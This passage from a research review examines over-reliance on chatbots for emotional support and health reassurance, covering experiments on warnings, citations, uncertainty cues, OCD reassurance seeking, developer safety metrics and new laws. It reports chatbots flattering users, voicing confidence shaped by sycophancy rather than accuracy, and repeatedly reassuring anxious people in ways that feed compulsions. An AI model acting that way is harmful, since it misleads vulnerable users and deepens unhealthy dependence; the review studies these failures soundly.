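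The cards lowered average trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (d = −0.45). Cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones, but explaining how the models work made no significant difference. However, people who saw the cards felt no more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot (3.85, compared with 3.97 for the brief notice). In written comments, many resolved to be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

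Lower trust is an improvement only if trust was already too high. Zhou and colleagues point out that, among people who saw only the brief notice, those who knew least about language models trusted them most, and that the cards brought this group's trust closer to that of better-informed people. This suggests that the cards corrected some overtrust, although the knowledge test had only two questions and nobody measured the chatbot's reliability. Unchanged confidence is also hard to interpret, because some people may have been too confident before.

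The results for individual purposes are more relevant to emotional support. Participants rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot and a traditional search engine for each of five purposes. The cards reduced their preference for chatbots for medical questions (d = −0.29), and perhaps for therapeutic support (d = −0.25, p = 0.055). The effect for companionship was negligible (d = −0.07), and companionship was the only purpose for which participants preferred the chatbot whichever warning they saw.

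This could reflect functional specificity. A person who learns that chatbots get medical facts wrong has little reason to think they are worse at keeping someone company. But the estimates are imprecise, and the researchers did not report testing whether the effects differed between uses. A list of search results is also a poor alternative to a chatbot for companionship, even if some results lead to forums. Comparing the chatbot with a friend or a helpline might have produced a different answer.

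We have little evidence on whether the brief notices have any effect, since Zhou and colleagues used one as their baseline. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a survey of 52 people, found that a disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people thought it had influenced them. Even when there was no disclaimer, participants rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average, so their ratings can't be taken at face value. Some took a disclaimer about AI as a sign of honesty and felt more confident as a result. A notice meant to lower trust could therefore sometimes raise it, but the survey is too small to show how often.

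### Source links and signs of uncertainty

A source link or a sign of uncertainty can differ from one answer to the next, unlike a general warning, so it could improve resolution. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports the best recent result, from two online experiments with claims about data such as records of website visits. Links to the underlying analysis tended to make correct claims seem more accurate. When the software also highlighted inconsistencies between a claim and the data, incorrect claims seemed less accurate. The software could do part of the checking for people because it had data to compare the claims with, but there is no such data when a user asks what a sister meant by a short text message.

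With ordinary links, users have to check the sources themselves. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), participants used several chatbots that cited sources. ChatGPT's links received the most attention, but people hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Most participants were still satisfied with the answers. An unopened link is also weak evidence that an answer is accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models that were instructed to cite their sources. Each did so in 85% to 98% of its answers, but citing sources was not associated with accuracy.

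In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) compared source links with indicators of the chatbot's confidence in an experiment with 5,151 people. Participants read a correct or incorrect answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw the chatbot's confidence expressed as a label, a percentage or wording, some saw sources, and some saw neither. Both kinds of indicator had small effects on how people judged the chatbot, but these disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever indicator they saw.

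People also disagree about what a chatbot's confidence means. In eight interviews that Warren and colleagues held beforehand, some participants thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to, even though the figure was meant to guide her checking.

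These signs can improve resolution only if chatbots express less confidence when they are wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. According to *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, chatbots' expressed confidence may depend more on sycophancy and consistency with their earlier replies than on accuracy. If so, a chatbot could sound most confident when a frightened user has already insisted on one explanation.

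More detailed uncertainty cues do not necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants agreed with the model more often when individual words were coloured by the model's uncertainty than when they saw no uncertainty cues. When they saw uncertainty for each step of the reasoning, they checked the web less. None of the designs reliably made participants' answers more accurate. An uncertainty score for each step or for the whole answer also lowered participants' confidence in their own answers, which would be unhelpful for anxious users who turn to a chatbot because they doubt themselves.

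### Users who cannot check or do not try

Jaidka and Cai argue that links and signs of uncertainty are passive, so they fail many users. A user has to open the link or notice the hedge and then interpret it, which requires both the ability and the motivation to check an answer. Combining ability and motivation gives four types of user, each likely to make a different error.

| Able to check | Motivated to check | Likely error | What Jaidka and Cai expect to help |
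|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Few, as their trust is closest to calibrated | Quick ways to verify answers |
| Yes | No | Complacent overtrust | A short delay before the answer, with a preview of its sources |
| No | Yes | Misplaced confidence in weak checks, or frustration and giving up | A dialogue that guides them through weighing the evidence |
| No | No | Overtrust based on fluency | A required step before they use the answer, or a note on how other users checked it |

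Some evidence supports treating ability and motivation separately. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who already trusted chatbots were less likely to check an answer elsewhere. People who knew more about chatbots did not check more often, but they answered more accurately when the chatbot was wrong. Knowledge seems to have improved their ability to evaluate what they read without increasing their motivation to check it.

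For unmotivated users, Jaidka and Cai propose building a moment of thought into the conversation. They cite 2021 experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on bad AI advice if they had to wait for it or give their own answer first. These methods worked better than explanations, but people were less satisfied with them. However, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a newer experiment in which overriding the AI's advice was more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. A prompt that only makes people more sceptical could therefore leave them worse off.

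The four types suit factual questions better than emotional ones. Jaidka and Cai base ability on subject expertise and knowledge of AI, but neither lets a user check whether an ex-partner will call, so nearly everyone is unable to check the answers to such questions. Motivation also varies from moment to moment. Jaidka and Cai point out that emotional load can stop people from checking who otherwise would. An anxious person may therefore be careful in the afternoon and accept the first comforting reply at night.

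People who seek reassurance may check answers far too much. Jaidka and Cai propose that a chatbot should add delays and prompts when the stakes are high and the user accepts answers quickly without following them up, and remove them when the user starts to verify. Under this rule, someone who asks about the same headache for the fourth time and compares the answer with three websites would seem to be using the chatbot well, so it would make checking easier for a person who needs help to stop.

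### How users could learn whether the advice was good

Feedback on results may do more to correct trust than cues attached to answers. In quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback made trust follow an adviser's record, and it made the indicators tested by Warren and colleagues irrelevant. Emotional support has no set of correct answers to check against, but a company could give users some of the missing information.

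A chatbot could give users feedback on its advice by checking in later. If a user plans to confront a brother about money, the chatbot could record the plan, the outcome the user expects and the outcome it predicts, then ask two weeks later what happened. It should ask about events, such as whether the two are still speaking, because asking whether the advice helped would mostly measure relief. Over time, users could compare results for different kinds of advice, which might improve the resolution and functional specificity of their trust.

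Check-ins still couldn't show what would have happened without the advice, and they would rarely expose a chatbot that reassures everyone. They would also have to be frequent. In the earlier invented example, a chatbot brought relief in 85% of sessions but gave good advice in only 55%. If users learned from check-ins in some sessions and from relief in the rest, they would need accurate check-ins on two sessions out of three to bring their trust down to 0.65. Few people would tolerate that many, although fewer might be enough if users gave a check-in more weight than an ordinary session.

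If a record of check-ins shows an anxious user that nine of ten feared events never happened, it might build their confidence in coping without the chatbot. But a check-in about a worry the user had forgotten could revive it.

A second way would be to publish reliability figures for each function. Some of the data exist. In the crisis benchmark by Rein and colleagues, models were much better at recognising a crisis than at calming the situation. Users who knew this would have reason to trust the two functions differently. However, the figures would need updating with every new model version, and they depend heavily on the test, as the higher scores on the benchmark by Vowels and colleagues suggest.

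Such figures also describe test conversations rather than the user's own. Zhou and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably estimate how often a prompt leads to harm, because people can ask a chatbot anything and its answers vary. They suggest instead showing people where harm is likely to occur. A plain ranking, such as "better at explaining exercises than at judging danger", might be easier to justify than a percentage and harder to misread, and it would still address resolution.

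None of the studies discussed here tested whether later check-ins or reliability figures for separate functions change reliance among people seeking emotional support. Jaidka and Cai also present the effects of their proposed delays, prompts and guided dialogues as predictions to test.

### Whether warnings could do harm

Warnings could turn people away from useful help, but in the student experiment, those who read the boundary warning were slightly more willing to use the chatbot as a supplement and more willing to seek professional help. These were intentions about an imaginary service, however, and the researchers did not measure whether the warning made anyone more anxious. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, some participants concluded that AI could not be trusted at all. If a person with no other support reached this conclusion, they could lose a helpful way to talk through their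 feelings as well as an unreliable source of diagnoses.

Reminders that a chatbot is not human may carry a different risk. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo about laws that require such reminders, including some in New York and California. They point out that people who form relationships with chatbots generally know they are talking to a machine, and often confide in it because it won't judge or gossip. Reminding isolated people that their only source of comfort is not human could make them feel more alone. This is an argument rather than an experimental result. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them.

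Some warnings address a mistake that users have not made. A reminder that a chatbot isn't human might help someone who believes it has feelings, but it doesn't help users judge whether the chatbot's advice on a quarrel is sound.

For people with health anxiety or panic, a warning that the answer may be wrong can become another reason to ask again. But leaving it out would be unsafe, because symptoms such as chest pain are sometimes an emergency. Explaining what to do may partly solve this problem. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which frightening health messages worked better when they included such instructions. People can act on a list of symptoms that call for urgent care, whereas "AI can make mistakes" only gives them a reason to doubt. Even with clear instructions, a person may keep asking questions, as Pan did when he talked to ChatGPT about his blood pressure.

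## Changing the chatbot's behaviour and the care around it

Developers can change how people rely on a chatbot without changing how much they trust it. A chatbot that helps someone stop asking about a headache reduces reliance directly, and one that gives better advice makes existing reliance more justified. Cheaper therapy gives the user a better alternative without changing the chatbot or the user's trust in it. These measures could help even people whose trust is already accurate.

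### Replying to repeated requests for reassurance

The clinical case for changing a chatbot's replies comes from research on accommodation, which means helping someone carry out a compulsion, for example by reassuring them that an obsession is untrue. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, explains that accommodation tends to make OCD worse, even when it comes from a loving relative. In exposure and response prevention, the standard behavioural treatment, the person instead faces what frightens them and practises not carrying out the compulsion. If the compulsion is asking for reassurance, they practise leaving the question unanswered and living with the doubt.

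Chatbots can undermine this treatment without anyone noticing. Barkhuff analysed 100 Reddit posts about OCD and AI, and 31 described AI-related compulsions, such as seeking reassurance, confessing or getting the AI to make decisions. One poster had stopped asking friends for reassurance and thought the friends saw this as a sign of recovery, but the poster was now asking ChatGPT instead. A therapist can teach a family to stop accommodating, but that achieves less if a chatbot accommodates the person instead.

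A chatbot could apply the same clinical principle in steps. The first time someone asks whether a headache means a tumour, it would answer properly and list the symptoms that call for urgent care. If they asked again, it would check whether anything had changed, because a new symptom would need a new answer. If nothing had changed, it would point out that the question was the same and refer to the earlier answer without rewording it. It would also acknowledge the fear and suggest that the person carry on with what they had been doing for half an hour before asking again.

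Pan's conversations with ChatGPT suggest why rewording matters, since its second set of criteria for his blood pressure gave him more numbers to check. By contrast, he valued his bandmates' encouragement because it helped him keep doing what mattered to him while he was still anxious.

Pan and colleagues propose "closure" as a design aim, meaning that the chatbot helps a person stop repeatedly checking or asking for reassurance. They would judge it by whether the checking stops and whether the same worry returns in later episodes, not just by whether the chatbot suggested stopping. Evaluators would also have to distinguish reassurance seeking from monitoring that a doctor has prescribed, which is difficult when, for example, a person uses the same blood pressure cuff for both.

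Chatbots have often missed the anxiety behind a question. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) tested three models on a small set of health questions. In one case, the user said doctors had judged their chest pain benign more than 20 times and had advised against seeking more reassurance. GPT-5 recognised possible anxiety in 38% of its replies, gave direct reassurance in 52% and offered help with anxiety in 24%. Gemini gave less reassurance (24%) but never offered help with anxiety. The margins of error are nearly 20 percentage points and newer models may do better, but a chatbot that withholds reassurance is clearly not always helping the user manage without it.

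Researchers may also disagree about what a good reply is. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) includes a simulated teacher who has a lump near her collarbone and a doctor's appointment booked. She asks for reassurance, not solutions, though she knows that reassurance helps her for about twelve minutes. The evaluation scored models on holding back advice, and GPT-4.1 (9.0) did much better than GPT-5 (4.5). But a therapist trained in exposure and response prevention might prefer some gentle advice about breaking the cycle of seeking reassurance. This is a single scenario, but it shows that a chatbot can score well for giving users what they ask for when they need something else.

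The study that comes closest to testing better replies used simulated users. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, had a language model play people with OCD, insecure attachment, depression, psychosis or mania in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Another model rated each reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. The researchers then replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and continued the conversation. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in the original version, a small but lasting effect.

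That experiment covered all kinds of concerning replies, so it doesn't show that declining to repeat reassurance works. Concerning behaviour was lowest for simulated users with OCD and for those who wanted reassurance. Chatbots may handle these conversations fairly well, or the overall rating may miss the harm of repeating reassurance that would be harmless if given once. The ratings correlated only moderately with those of individual clinicians (0.49), but clinicians' ratings correlated even less with each other (0.41).

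None of these studies tested the approach on anxious people. One of Barkhuff's posters reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions, while another said it had encouraged their compulsions. Barkhuff suggests that chatbots could decline repeated questions or pause conversations that have lasted for hours. An abrupt refusal might send a frightened person to another chatbot or a search engine. Letting users set these limits themselves when they are calm might work better, much as a patient and therapist agree on which questions the family will stop answering.

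### Detecting over-reliance in conversations

A chatbot can respond to over-reliance only if it can recognise it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out those that were only role-play. Annotators looked for 14 behaviours related to emotional over-reliance, and separately for signs that the relationship with the AI had caused harm, such as distress or loss of confidence. They found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2% of the histories but signs of harm in only 10.5%.

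The first figure shouldn't be read as the share of users who over-rely. The two most common behaviours, sharing private matters and treating the AI as a genuine companion, made up 62% of all instances. Neither is over-reliance if the chatbot does its job well and the person has no better listener. Even behaviours that sound more worrying, such as letting the AI judge whether one's feelings are justified, are hard to assess without knowing how good its judgement was. Just five histories contained 61% of the flagged messages.

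Language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours well enough to meet the researchers' standard. The two exceptions were returning compulsively and no longer needing to talk to other people, which are probably the closest to over-reliance in the ordinary sense. These behaviours were also the rarest, with six instances between them, so there was little to test on. Compulsive return might be easier to detect from when a person visits than from what they write.

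Detection would be less accurate in everyday use than in the test, where one message in five showed the behaviour. In the full data, annotators found emotional dependence on the AI in only 1.4% of users' messages. Suppose a detector catches 80% of such messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In the test, 80% of its alarms would be correct. At the real rate, only about 19% would be:

0.80 × 0.014 / (0.80 × 0.014 + 0.05 × 0.986) ≈ 0.19

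The models in the test could also read up to five messages after the one they were judging, which a chatbot replying in real time cannot do. Nguyen and colleagues sensibly recommend acting on patterns that recur and build up rather than single messages, and matching the response to the level of risk. A false alarm would do little harm if the chatbot only asked whether the person had talked to anyone else, but considerable harm if it ended the conversation.

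### Asking questions instead of giving advice

A chatbot can avoid giving bad advice, and leave the decision to the user, by giving no advice at all. Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel (2026), in *Trust by Design*, built a chatbot called CASELy on this principle. Students write about a difficult situation at university, and the chatbot asks them one question at a time based on what they have written. It doesn't recommend or interpret anything, and it ends by summarising their thoughts in their own language.

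The pilot had only four participants, three who used the dialogue and one who did not. The three rated their experience at 1.50 on average and the fourth at 0. The researchers conclude that limiting the chatbot's authority can produce appropriate reliance, but they did not measure reliance or whether it matched the chatbot's reliability. One participant said that the chatbot "tells you that you think correctly", and so seems to have treated it as a judge despite its design.

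Asking questions may suit someone who is deciding whether to change courses and has time to think. It suits someone seeking reassurance less well, because each question gives them something else to examine. One person Vecchione's team interviewed said that a chatbot's constant questions made them spiral. For someone with chest pain, a clear instruction to get help is much safer than questions to reflect on.

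### Less warmth and different kinds of memory

Developers could also make chatbots behave less like friends. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer chatbots increased attachment without improving emotional health, so reducing warmth should do the average user little harm. Some users would still react badly. Nguyen and colleagues describe a man who told Replika about his wife's infidelity and became angry at its failure to listen when it replied by asking his name. A deliberately distant chatbot could provoke the same reaction. It may be better to limit behaviour that encourages attachment, such as a chatbot hinting that it misses the user, and leave ordinary kindness alone.

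Personalisation is another likely cause of attachment, because a chatbot that remembers someone's sister can seem to care. In their five-day experiment on relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that remembered nothing, one with summaries of the previous days' conversations, or one with a profile based on a long questionnaire. Personalisation made no measurable difference to how close people felt to the chatbot or how competent they found it. At first it made them less willing to take the chatbot's advice (d = −0.35 with summaries and −0.41 with a profile), though the researchers think this gap narrowed over the week.

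The researchers tested over-reliance with a separate task. Participants had to suggest unusual uses for a household object and believed that part of their bonus depended on the suggestions being plausible. The AI suggested some impossible uses, and participants with personalised chatbots accepted no more of these than other participants. Those whose chatbot had a memory may have accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions (d = 0.17), but this result was exploratory.

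Repeated use had clearer effects than personalisation, which did not measurably increase participants' belief in their own abilities. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to act on its advice. Their ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change. Trust and reliance seem to have grown while reliability stayed the same, but the experiment can't confirm this because the researchers didn't measure the quality of the advice or whether anyone's relationships improved. Each day also had its own topic, which may have affected the ratings.

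How a chatbot is personalised may affect people's other relationships. After five days, participants whose chatbot either had no memory or remembered their conversations were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before. Those whose chatbot used a questionnaire profile stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a profile seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a replacement for a person. The evidence is modest, but developers could test questionnaire profiles without making their chatbots less useful.

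### What developers measure

Of the developers discussed here, OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures on emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) describes an update to ChatGPT made with more than 170 mental health experts. With the update, 65–80% fewer replies fell short of the company's standards for conversations about distress. OpenAI also introduced a test for replies that break its rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. The company estimated that 0.15% of users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*.

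OpenAI now runs this test in long conversations with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, reports the share of replies that followed the company's rules. It also reports a separate test that applies stricter standards for users under 18.

| Model | Emotional reliance, simulated conversations | Emotional reliance, under-18 standards | Self-harm, simulated conversations |
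|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% | – | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% | 92.7% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.8% | 94.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 96.1% | 92.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 96.5% | 92.7% | 91.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than the model it replaced on both emotional reliance and self-harm, but only the drop on self-harm was statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway, and reported that undesirable replies had not increased when it tried the model with real users.

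Small differences in these percentages can matter in a long conversation. If 1.1% of replies break the rules and each reply is independent, about 10% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one violation. At 3.9%, about 33% would. Violations should be much rarer in real conversations, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases.

The next major model, GPT-6 Astra, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of the under-18 test, including emotional reliance, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI trains it not to take part in romantic role-play with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for their real relationships. It should not encourage users of any age to form relationships that are exclusive or create dependency. Another safeguard encourages teenagers to take breaks from long sessions.

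Anthropic's post about protecting users' well-being focuses instead on conversations about suicide and self-harm and on reducing sycophancy. In its summary of tests on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported in general terms that the model performed about as well on user well-being as Claude Opus 4.8. It reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave some worse replies about suicide and self-harm, a problem it largely corrected by changing Claude's standing instructions. Less sycophancy should make a chatbot's advice more reliable, but it wouldn't necessarily make an anxious person ask for advice less often.

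These tests measure what the chatbot writes, not how people come to rely on it. Someone could ask the same question about a mole thirty times and receive thirty accurate, friendly answers, none of which encourages dependence. That conversation would fail only if the rules count the repetition as a problem. Developers could measure reliance more directly by tracking how often users return to a question the chatbot has already answered, and whether a new model changes how often they do.

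### Commercial incentives

Companies may be reluctant to reduce reliance because they want people to keep using their products. Vecchione and colleagues argue that validation, human-like cues and constant availability make a chatbot feel helpful but harder to stop using. They cite an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after users complained of excessive validation. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not considered the problem a serious enough safety concern to block the launch.

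Chatbot companies have reasons both to discourage heavy use and to encourage attachment. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays the same for ten messages as for a thousand, and each message uses computing power that the company has to pay for. OpenAI's break reminders also discourage longer sessions. But people who feel attached to a chatbot are probably less likely to cancel, and in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, more than half of participants preferred the agreeable version. A company that made its chatbot less agreeable could lose customers to one that didn't, which is an argument for rules that apply to every company.

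### What the law requires

Most of the new legal duties concern disclosure and crises. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

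California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must maintain and publish a protocol for suicidal users. Operators who know that a user is a minor must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year on their crisis referrals. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

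Illinois regulates AI therapy rather than AI companionship. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients therapeutically. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy.

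The European Union's AI Act requires providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from engagement, but this inquiry did not set any rules.

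The break reminder for minors is the provision most directly aimed at heavy use, but a reminder every three hours would miss a frightened user who asks one question every twenty minutes and closes the app each time. Reminders that the chatbot isn't human mostly repeat what users already know, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argued. Crisis protocols could reduce over-reliance by making chatbots more reliable where mistakes are most dangerous.

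The Illinois law should keep unproven products from presenting themselves as therapists, which removes a misleading reason to trust them. But general assistants that don't claim to offer therapy can still talk about anxiety, so some users may switch from apps designed for emotional support to products that weren't. The EU's ban comes closest to addressing designs that deliberately deepen dependence, though proving significant harm would be difficult. An early version of California's bill would have required operators to take steps against rewards that encourage more use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

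### Access to care and the cost of withdrawing comfort

Referring users to human help works only if they can get that help. Nguyen and colleagues describe a woman who confided in a chatbot called Lexa about her family. When it encouraged her to see a therapist, she replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. The suggestion would have met most clinical standards, but it reminded her of what she couldn't have. A chatbot would make a better referral by first asking what the person had already tried and could pay for, then offering something they could use that evening, such as a free helpline or help writing to a friend.

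Better access to care would reduce over-reliance by giving people other sources of support. Some of the people Vecchione's team interviewed had unreliable insurance or had lost access to therapy when their jobs changed. A chatbot subscription cost them about $20 a month. If they could see an affordable therapist within a week, they could use the chatbot less without changing their opinion of it.

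Access to other support would probably not be enough on its own, since nearly all the English pupils who used AI for support already had another source. People who fear judgement or want an answer at 3am would still have reasons to use a chatbot. Useful care for them might include text-based services or treatment for reassurance seeking.

Until better care exists, limiting what chatbots do can harm people who depend on them. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research cited by Nguyen and colleagues. In the case of the invented users Finn and Grace, a limit that made both of them cope alone would raise Finn's chance of calming down from 60% to 70% but cut Grace's from 60% to 30%. Such a limit would do more good than harm only if people like Finn outnumbered people like Grace by more than three to one.

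Nobody knows that ratio for anxious users, but a developer can avoid some of the guesswork by limiting one kind of reply at a time. If the chatbot declines to answer the same health question again, Grace can still talk to it after a quarrel, and it can keep talking with her while the fear passes.
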